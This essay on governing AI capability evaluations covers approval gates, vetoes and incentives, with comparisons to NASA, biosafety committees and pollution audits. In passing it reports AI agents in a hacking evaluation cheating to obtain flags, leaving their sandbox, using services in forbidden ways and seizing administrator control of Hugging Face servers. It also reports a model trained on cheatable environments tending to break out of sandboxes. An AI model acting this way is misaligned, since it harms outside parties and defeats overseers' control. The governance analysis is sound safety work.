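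DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that its 2019 survey also found no evidence that more formal outside review reduced failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

DORA's explanation is that people far from the work may not understand a change. A slow board also encourages engineers to release changes in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong. DORA recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, and this still separates duties.

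The results are correlations in self-reported data. If organisations with many failures tend to set up boards, and the boards bring their failure rates down to the average, the survey would find no link between boards and failures even though the boards had worked. The 2.6 figure is also partly circular, because an organisation counts as a low performer partly because it delivers slowly.

DORA considers any new finding suspect until others have replicated it. The finding on streamlined approval has at least recurred, since it is in DORA's core model, which is meant for recurring findings. The evidence is good enough to give an ordinary software company reason to hesitate before setting up an approval board.

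### Does this apply to rare disasters?

The DORA findings are much weaker evidence about rare, severe failures. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and 10% of them cause some kind of failure. A board that prevents one disaster every ten years would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 9.99%. No survey would detect the difference, but the board could easily be worth having.

Ordinary software teams can also usually undo a bad change. Google, for instance, releases much of its software in stages, starting with a small share of users. Engineers watch for errors and withdraw the new version if something goes wrong. The small trial in an evaluation is based on the same idea. But once a model has copied a real company's customer records, no one can undo the damage.

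Small changes probably help in both settings. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes, according to the engineering wiki sysdesign-wiki. An evaluation team might change the network one day and the monitor another, so that the cause is easier to find if something breaks.

Google's production readiness reviews may be a better model than an approval board. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how a reliability team examines a service before agreeing to run it. Members of that team will have to repair the service if it fails at night, so they have a good reason to reject vague answers. An evaluation team could use the same incentive by letting the on-call responders judge whether the written limits are clear enough to act on.

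The DORA evidence counts mainly against approval by a committee of senior managers who meet every fortnight and don't understand the changes they review. None of it counts against having a specialist test whether a sandbox is sealed. DORA also recommends more scrutiny for risky changes than for others, which fits sending only the riskiest tests through all eight gates.

### What happens when a gate cannot keep up?

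At Anthropic, software reviewed every training environment before and during training, and a person had to judge each one it flagged. By spring 2026, staff were producing new environments faster than this system could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than people could fix or remove them. Anthropic also discovered that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

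These problems led to the month-long freeze in April. During the freeze, some teams rebuilt the system and its review process around an agreed specification, while environment owners tested and repaired their own environments. More than 10% of the environments in use were flagged, and each had to be repaired and then pass a new certification before it could return to training.

The freeze must have been expensive, but it was probably the right choice. If 100 flags arrive each week and reviewers can judge 80 properly, the backlog grows by 20 a week. Reviewers could keep up by spending a fifth less time on each flag, or managers could let some environments through without review. Slowing the supply of new environments is the only option that doesn't lower the standard of review.

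Even with enough time, reviewers make mistakes, as some at Anthropic did when they dismissed correct flags as false positives. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 environments are faulty, and that the software flags 90 of the faulty ones and, by mistake, 90 of the sound ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of the correct flags, they return 18 faulty environments to use. The software missed ten, so in this example improving the reviewers' decisions would help more than improving the software.

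Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more accurate. But the owners want their environments back in use, so they should not make the final decision on a flag.

The faults can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and none of the company's public models that took the same tests misbehaved as much. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove may have contributed to the July incidents, but doesn't regard them as the only cause.

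Anthropic also began a large security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. While Anthropic was tightening its control of training, contractors were running its models in sandboxes that nobody had properly checked. Before deciding where to put its review gates, a developer should list every place where its models can act, including those it does not own.

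### Which checks should be automatic?

Software should do any check that has a clear answer and must be repeated often, because a tired engineer may skip one after running many evaluations. It can try to reach the internet, search for real companies with the same name, run the designer's solution, stage a violation and compare the live settings with the approved ones. The system should keep the model disconnected until every check passes, so that nobody has to argue about whether a particular check was necessary.

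People should decide the questions that have no clear answer, such as whether the test needs internet access, whether the written limits leave an obvious gap, whether a new model is capable enough to invalidate an old approval, and whether a warning is really a false alarm. Automation should give them more time for these questions. If a reviewer spends 50 minutes of each hour reading network settings, having a script read them instead would give the reviewer five or six times as long to think about the model.

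Automatic checks are not enough. A script that compared the settings with the plan would have passed AISI's July test, because the plan included the open connection. The reviewer at the approval gate should therefore write down why each connection is needed for this particular model, and why each missing safeguard has to be left out. If the only reason is that the previous model was tested the same way, the run should wait.

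## Who can refuse permission for an evaluation, and who can overrule the refusal?

A safety reviewer can delay a run only if the organisation has given them the power to refuse it. OpenAI's two published frameworks set out who decides whether to release a model, but they name nobody who can refuse permission for a dangerous test. By November 2026 the company required an approved safety case for any evaluation in which a model works as an agent. This requirement is close to a permit, though it is unclear who approves the safety case. NASA and American biology laboratories have much older systems for refusing dangerous work, and their experience suggests that a refusal should hold until a named senior person overrules it in writing.

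### Advice, vetoes and reversals

Suppose that on 7 July a safety reviewer at OpenAI had objected to restarting ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation whose agents had just taken over an internal server. If the reviewer could only give advice, the manager who wanted the results could have restarted it that afternoon anyway. If the reviewer had a veto that management could overrule, the evaluation would have stayed off until someone more senior accepted the risk. If only the board could lift the veto, the chief executive could not have restarted the evaluation without the board's approval.

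| | Advice | Veto that management can overrule | Veto that only the board can lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for running the test after an objection | The manager who runs it | The executive who overrules the veto | The directors who vote to lift it |
| What happens while people disagree | The test can go ahead | The test waits | The test waits |
| What record an override leaves | Possibly none | A signed decision with reasons | A recorded vote |

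An overridable veto blocks a test until the chief executive acts to overrule it, whereas the executive can reject advice by never opening the reviewer's email. A determined executive can get the test done either way, but a veto lets the board count the overrides. If management overrules a reviewer nine times out of ten, either the reviewer is too cautious or management isn't listening, and a director could read the files to find out which. If the reviewer only gives advice, the board may never learn of the objections.

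A board's veto gives better protection against a chief executive who badly wants a result, but directors meet rarely and know little about sandboxes. Such a veto makes sense for a few exceptional tests each year but would be unworkable for routine ones.

Some boards can only reverse a decision after management has made it. This is much weaker than a veto, because the test starts before the board reverses the decision. The agents gained administrator control at Hugging Face within hours, and few boards could hear about a decision and reverse it that quickly.

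A useful record of an override would include the objection in the reviewer's own words, the name of the person who overruled it, their reasons, and the circumstances in which the permission lapses. OpenAI already does something similar for releases. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, staff document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. If AISI's permission for open internet access had lapsed whenever a more capable model was introduced, somebody would have had to reconsider it before the July tests.

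### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards for each launch the framework covers. It recommends launching the model, gathering more evidence or adding safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says the leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice.

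The group advises but cannot veto a launch. It does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

The chief executive or their designate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, after which the leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI uses this arrangement to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. It also gives members who want another term some reason not to displease the leadership, though nobody has shown that a member lost their place for objecting.

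OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major launches. It does not specifically require its leaders to record when they reject the group's advice, or why, although that would be the most useful information for a director.

The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above the company's leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee's power grew in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed terms for OpenAI's restructuring that let it require more safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference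 site, also lists the power to halt releases, but its own fact-check found that the source it cites doesn't state this explicitly.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so some of these details may change. In May, the company still referred readers to the 2025 text for its rules on who approves a launch.

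### Do these powers cover an evaluation?

The *Preparedness Framework* does not specify who may permit or refuse an evaluation. The advisory group can ask for more tests, including expensive ones by outside specialists, but OpenAI does not explicitly give it the power to refuse one. OpenAI seems to have assumed when writing the document that tests reveal danger without causing any. That was reasonable in April 2025, when the company believed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like hacking.

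Two passages come close to answering the question. For models at the "High" level of capability, more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. If a sandbox counts as critical infrastructure, an engineer would need approval to open a network connection, but not necessarily to start a test that uses the connection. For models at the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether a hacking test on an unfinished model counts as development or as a way to find out whether development should halt.

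The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't name anyone who approves tests either. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models in internal use. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary the job of overseeing these risks for EU purposes. The power to halt in the attorneys general's terms applies to releases, so it would not have covered the ExploitGym runs.

The company's later statements are stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. But OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes during the research stage, so a model could go through any number of dangerous tests without triggering this review. OpenAI also writes that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory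 group, so the group does not have to review all of them.

*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) mentions Astra's compulsory alignment evaluation, which has the same limit. The test itself may not have needed anyone's permission.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system to track and stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that Control Room's rules require every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case. These jobs include evaluations, so a hacking test now needs approval before it starts. Raj does not report who gives this approval or who can overrule a refusal.

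OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for a structured safety document, or safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to a summary on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run.

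The guidelines concern training, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. If OpenAI applied the same rule to evaluations, any of these people could refuse a hacking test. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule one of these vetoes. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves all final decisions on the matters it covers to the chief executive or a designate, so a vice president's refusal is probably not absolute.

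OpenAI has refused to let work proceed. When it tightened its rules in August, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that the safety department has been under Glaese since a reorganisation in July. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change by saying that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in the design of models. That is a real advantage, but the arrangement has a weakness, because a manager responsible for both research and safety has to refuse her own department's work.

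### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Most developers tie their strongest rules to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company that organises its policy this way will naturally give people power over what happens after a model reaches a threshold, and may think less about the tests that show whether the model has reached it.

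A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees Anthropic's policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, this officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether the safeguards for a model near a threshold were good enough. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

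Since two people had to make the judgement, the officer seems to have had something close to a veto over the chief executive. The board and the trust had a weaker right to be told in advance, which gave them a chance to object before anything happened. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so these details show how the company designed the role but may not match its present rules.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed the general release of a model that reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. The company named several such bodies, including its AGI Safety Council. A September 2025 revision extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal uses. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to a group of senior managers. Meta would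 not release a model it judged "high" risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one it judged "critical".

These powers cover training, internal use and release, but none clearly includes the power to refuse a particular hacking test. Someone at Anthropic had authority over such tests, because the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, but authority to stop all tests in an emergency does not necessarily include approving each one beforehand.

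### What NASA did after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers worried about the damage and asked for photographs, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally somebody would have had to prove it was safe. It also found that schedule pressure had affected managers' decisions.

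The board's 2003 report recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and all waivers (permissions to depart from a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. A shuttle manager could then no longer waive a safety requirement to meet a launch date.

NASA at first gave technical authority to engineers who answered to the agency's chief engineer. It soon spread that authority across its research and flight centres, where the experts were. It now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. The programmes they check do not fund them. The programme manager still runs the programme and answers for its success, but needs the relevant technical authority's formal agreement to accept certain safety risks. People whose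 lives would be at risk, such as astronauts, must also consent to that risk.

At NASA, anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their different positions, then present the case together to the next level of management and of technical authority. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, either side can appeal higher, up to the NASA administrator. The papers go into the programme's records, and the dissenter is told the outcome.

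NASA aims to settle a dissent before acting on the disputed decision, but its rules have allowed a programme manager to proceed at risk in the meantime, as long as the next level of management knows. An evaluation team that copied this exception would lose most of the benefit of a veto, because a hacking test could finish before the appeal was decided.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the shuttle's second flight after the loss of Columbia because foam on parts of the fuel tank might still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal further, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

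The safe return is almost no evidence that Griffin was right, since even a flight with a 5% chance of disaster would usually succeed. The episode is more informative about procedure, because everyone knew who had objected, on what grounds, and who had taken responsibility. OpenAI has not yet published enough for anyone to reconstruct its July restart in this way.

NASA's example has limits. A shuttle launch took months to prepare and happened a few times a year, while an evaluation team may want to start several tests in a week. Griffin, who decided the final appeal, was also responsible for the schedule and the budget, so he faced the same pressures that had worried the investigation board. The astronauts had also agreed to fly, whereas the outsiders whom AI models targeted in July had not agreed to be involved.

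### Biosafety committees

American biologists have needed permission for some genetic experiments since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued guidelines for such work. An institution that takes NIH money for this work must have a biosafety committee with at least five members. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interests.

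The rules depend on the risk. For many experiments with dangerous organisms, researchers need the committee's approval before they begin. For some less risky work, they may begin as soon as they notify the committee, which reviews the plan afterwards. Much routine work is exempt. A few experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat the infection it causes, may also need the NIH director's approval.

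If a committee member is involved in a project, expects to be, or has a direct financial interest in it, they may answer the committee's questions but may not take part in the review or approval. The people who know most about an experiment are often those who want to do it, and this rule lets the committee consult them without letting them approve it. The same rule would suit test designers.

If the guidelines do not clearly cover an experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH has decided what containment to require.

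An AI developer could copy the levels fairly directly. A written chemistry quiz that gives the model no tools could be exempt. A test in a standard sealed sandbox could start once the team had notified the reviewer and the automatic checks had passed. A hacking test with the safeguards off would need approval first, and any test with the safeguards off and internet access might also need the chief executive's signature.

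The comparison is weaker in other respects. Biologists classify organisms by the diseases they are known to cause, but nobody knows what a new model can do until it has been tested. Most of the committee's members work at the institution whose projects they review, so they may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague. The rules are enforceable mainly because NIH can withdraw its money, and no funder has the same power over a large AI company.

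### Would an independent veto make tests safer?

The main argument for an independent veto is that deadlines distort judgement. A manager who delays a test knows the consequences of the delay, but the breach it might prevent is only a possibility, and the victims may be strangers. Even an honest, intelligent manager can easily conclude that the sandbox is probably fine, whereas a reviewer with no deadline has less reason to hope for that answer.

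When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side of a lawsuit, but any company that competes to release models would face the pressure he describes.

A veto protects against this pressure only if its holder can use it without putting their own position at risk. Someone whose job, bonus or reappointment depends on the manager they refuse will use it sparingly. It would be safer to give the holder a fixed term of several years, pay that doesn't depend on launches, and a guarantee that they can be dismissed only with the board's agreement.

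Like any reviewer, a veto holder may know too little to judge the work, and so needs the right to see incident records and question any member of staff. If a veto holder doesn't understand a network diagram, the team has to explain it better before the test can start, whereas it could go ahead if only an adviser were confused. Some refusals made for this reason will turn out to be unnecessary, and management can overrule them.

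The veto could also become a bottleneck, particularly if several people hold one. Take three senior managers who each recognise half of all dangerous plans and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, the numbers (which are invented) work out as follows:

| | Any one of the three can refuse | Two of the three must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans stopped | 87.5% | 50% |
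| Sound plans wrongly stopped | about 14% | about 0.7% |

OpenAI's guidelines for training use the rule in the middle column. Delaying one sound plan in seven to stop far more of the dangerous ones is probably worthwhile for a hacking test with the safeguards off, but it is not worthwhile for routine tests. The advantage shrinks if all three managers read the same summary and make the same mistakes.

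A time limit on reviews would help with delays, as long as a missed deadline does not count as approval. If the reviewer has not answered within two working days, for example, the request could pass to a deputy with the same power. Automatic approval would give teams a reason to submit plans when reviewers are likely to be away, such as just before a holiday.

Managers may also stop thinking about safety once it becomes somebody else's job. They might propose careless tests and leave the veto holder to find the faults. One good remedy, which IT之家 reports is in OpenAI's September guidelines, is to make the senior managers in charge of a training run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to count this in their performance reviews. Evaluations could work the same way, with the manager still answering for the test and the veto holder answering for the quality of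 the review. If the company blamed only the veto holder for accidents, the holder would have a strong reason to refuse every test.

Refusing a test can also do harm. If nobody runs a hacking test because the sandbox is inadequate, the developer may release the model without knowing how dangerous it is. This would be a strong argument for running the test anyway if the only alternative were to assume the model is harmless.

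OpenAI has a better rule for doubtful cases. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. After a refusal, a developer could likewise apply the safeguards for the more dangerous level until somebody can run the test safely. A manager who believes the model is harmless would then have a good reason to pay for a better sandbox, because only the test could get those safeguards removed.

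## How do incentives shape the way evaluations are set up?

Most of the incentives around an evaluation discourage strong containment. The people who set up a test get credit for a convincing result that arrives on time. Containment uses up their time and computing budget, while much of the damage from a breach falls on strangers. A team can therefore end up with a risky test without anyone being dishonest or especially careless. A manager does have a good reason to pay for a better sandbox when costly safeguards must stay on a model until somebody tests it safely.

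### Why do better tests tend to be riskier?

A designer who wants to find the most a model can do will make the task realistic, allow plenty of time and remove restrictions. *ExploitGym*, the paper behind the hacking evaluation in OpenAI's July incident, presents the test as realistic and describes exploitation as work that needs "sustained progress over long horizons". When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that the model and two related ones did better on ExploitGym the more they were allowed to reason. A tester who allowed less reasoning would get a lower score and might understate the danger.

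The same setting also made the test more dangerous, since agents tended to join the unauthorised message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This is probably partly because an agent that works for longer has more chances to come across something it shouldn't use. But OpenAI also found that some agents turned to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

Anthropic writes that hacking evaluations create "selection pressure" towards persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. A model scores zero if it gives up on a task or stops to ask whether a server is within the rules. If developers choose models and settings partly by these scores, they will tend to favour the ones that keep going.

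Longer runs do not always produce a better measurement. In July, most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, partly because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it as well. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

A team could try to find where more reasoning stops being worthwhile by recording honest solutions and attempts to break the rules at each reasoning budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the budget raises honest solutions from 60% to 68% and rule-breaking from 1% to 3%. Doubling it again raises honest solutions by only two points, to 70%, but rule-breaking by six, to 9%. The second doubling may still be worth doing for a few tasks in a stricter sandbox, but a designer whose manager asks only about the score has little reason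 to record the rule-breaking rate.

### When does a test need the internet?

Internet access makes a result more valid when the ability being tested includes using the live internet. An attacker can read documentation, look for newly published flaws and write to a company's staff, so a model that can't do these things may look weaker in a test than it would be if a criminal used it. But testers also give models internet access because it saves work, and they can easily claim they did it to make the test realistic.

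| Reason for access | Effect on the result | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading tools | None, if the tools are already installed | Install them before the run |
| Reading documentation | More realistic | A stored copy of the pages |
| Finding newly published flaws | More realistic | A stored copy that staff update before the run |
| Contacting people or companies | More realistic, but may harm them | Simulated people and companies |
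| Working on tasks with answers online | Less valid, because the model can look them up | No access |

The last case matters because ExploitGym's public code helped agents work out their flags. Internet access made that test more dangerous and its score a worse measure of hacking ability.

OpenAI wrote that its controls before July "balanced security and utility", since some work needed web pages or software packages. It gave agents these through internal services instead of a direct internet connection. The idea was reasonable, but in May agents in one training run used the web page service to create material on Hugging Face's site. A substitute for the internet is safe only if the model can't send anything out through it, so a store of saved pages is better than a service that fetches pages on request.

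By November OpenAI had concluded that the responsible approach was to train its most advanced models without live internet access. That rule applies to training and does not settle what a hacking evaluation needs. A tester who requests a live connection should at least be able to explain what the model will do with it that it could not do with a stored copy of online material.

### What do deadlines do to testing?

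Testing usually comes last before a launch. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose three weeks and have to drop something. Readers of the final report would notice a missing result but not a missing check of the network, so the check is easier to drop.

The best-known cases come from press reports about OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its launch that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had days for work that had once taken months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automation had made its process more efficient.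 That may well be true, but a faster test will not reveal something that testers notice only after weeks of trying.

OpenAI has since shown that it will delay a release. In August 2026 it told the US government that it planned to delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and says its new safety requirements slow its releases.

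Contractors may still have very little time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations, which would put pressure on any team, though neither Irregular nor Anthropic has blamed haste for their failure to notice the open connection.

Release dates explain less of the Hugging Face incident than one might expect, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The quick restart on 7 July suggests that people were in a hurry, but OpenAI has published nothing about whether they had a deadline.

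Competition can create the same hurry even without a deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, citing in part what would happen if one developer paused and its competitors did not. That is a serious argument about stopping development for months, but a poor one for skipping a sandbox check, since spending an afternoon on a network test would hardly put a company behind.

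### Who pays for monitoring?

OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, though the figure varies considerably by type of work. A spokesperson said that the cost falls under internal research and will not be passed on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost.

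It also has not said whose budget covers monitoring, which could affect how people behave. Suppose an evaluation team has enough computing power for 6,000 unmonitored runs. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each run needs, and that comes out of the team's budget, the team can do only 5,000. The manager loses 1,000 runs that would have made the result more precise, and in most months sees no benefit in return. If the company pays for monitoring separately, the team gains nothing by switching it off.

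Before July, OpenAI had suitable monitors but did not run them on the hacking evaluations. OpenAI says it thought other work was riskier, and no published evidence contradicts this. Saving money would also explain the choice, and the two explanations can overlap, because people find it easier to believe that a test is low-risk when treating it as risky would mean losing a sixth of their runs.

### Do people get used to warning signs?

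*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how this happened at NASA. On 28 January 1986, rubber seals in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. The design did not allow for any damage, but when it first appeared, in 1981, they investigated, calculated that there was still a margin of safety, and accepted it. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA challenged it.

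Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice an anomaly, find a reason to consider it acceptable, and then use it as the standard for judging the next one. On her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, which makes the process hard to notice from the inside. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

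A series of harmless anomalies is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one anomaly in ten leads to disaster, there is still a 35% chance that the first ten will all be harmless. The evidence is even weaker in AI tests, because the earlier anomalies came from less capable models.

People who have seen a few rule violations lead to no reported harm could naturally come to treat the next one as a nuisance, and some of the 2026 record fits this pattern. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an internal service in forbidden ways in May and again in June, when the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. No outsider had reported any harm by then. Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments, perhaps for a similar reason.

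But this is largely conjecture. Vaughan had years of NASA's internal records, in which engineers explained why they accepted each case of damage. OpenAI has published no comparable reasoning, and the warnings seem to have reached different people. The leaders who handled the July outage had never heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it. Their case better fits what Vaughan called "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's own divisions keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

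AISI's decision to leave internet access on is a closer match, because AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and admits it was slow to reconsider. Even here, Vaughan's term applies only if staff had seen warning signs in earlier runs and explained them away. If those runs were uneventful, the mistake was ordinary complacency. The open connection at Irregular does not fit, because both firms say they did not know about it, and so they could not have come to accept it.

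A team can guard against the process without knowing how common it is. Each time staff accept an anomaly, they should write down why, and what would change their minds. When another anomaly appears, its reviewer should compare it with the limits set for the run before looking at earlier anomalies.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients?

The best evidence that incentives can distort testing comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

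The system had sensible formal rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

The experiment covered 473 plants, of which a randomly chosen half kept the old system and the rest got a new one with four changes. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew that each had a 20% chance of a re-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

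Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which risked the harshest penalties.

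Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is strong evidence that professional integrity alone is not enough.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they could not separate their effects. They found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped further. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

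### Would it work for AI evaluators?

Outside evaluators have a similar conflict of interest. A developer usually chooses who tests its models and can choose someone else next time. A finding that a model is dangerous may delay a launch or require expensive safeguards. The comparison with Gujarat applies only to the pressure on evaluators, because no one has shown that an AI evaluator falsified a result for a client.

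Evaluators would still face pressure if developers did not pay them, because they also depend on developers for access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how this affected METR and Redwood Research's outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR took no money from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the published report.

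Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good relations with developers, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators have admitted this so openly. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that dependence on access can influence careful evaluators even when developers aren't paying them.

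In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood accepted that they could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator that would lose the work if it refused such terms is in roughly the same position as an auditor in the old Gujarat system.

Random assignment and a central pool could help if developers had to admit whichever qualified evaluator they were assigned. But there are few qualified evaluators, and with only three or four, each would still work with the same developers repeatedly and have reasons to stay on good terms with them. The pool could pay to train more evaluators.

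Re-checks of the kind used in plant audits would help AI evaluations more against dishonesty than against one-off mistakes, because dishonesty tends to be a habit. An audit team in Gujarat could cover 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, and each had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, it would have about a 96% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, a single honest mistake in a sandbox has only a 20% chance of a re-check. Re-checks are therefore a good way to keep evaluators honest about results, but every dangerous sandbox still needs its own test before the run.

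Capability evaluations also have no equivalent of a pollution reading. Two honest evaluators may get different scores because one gave the model better tools, and it would be unfair to dock the other's pay. Paying for accuracy could also make tests more dangerous, because an evaluator who earned more for finding a model's maximum capability would have another reason to allow longer runs and remove restrictions. Any bonus should therefore also depend on containment, for instance on whether an unannounced inspector finds the sandbox sealed and the monitor working.

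Finally, the Gujarat plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Better reports about AI models will do less good if nobody has to act on them.

### Developers have accepted real costs

Developers sometimes slow their work for safety despite incentives to keep going. After the Hugging Face attack and its early tests of Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access until it had a safer set-up. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

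OpenAI has not said how much the two-week pause cost, and it notes that some research continued. Still, two weeks is a long time when developers are racing each other, and a company that cared only about speed would not have volunteered to pause for that long.

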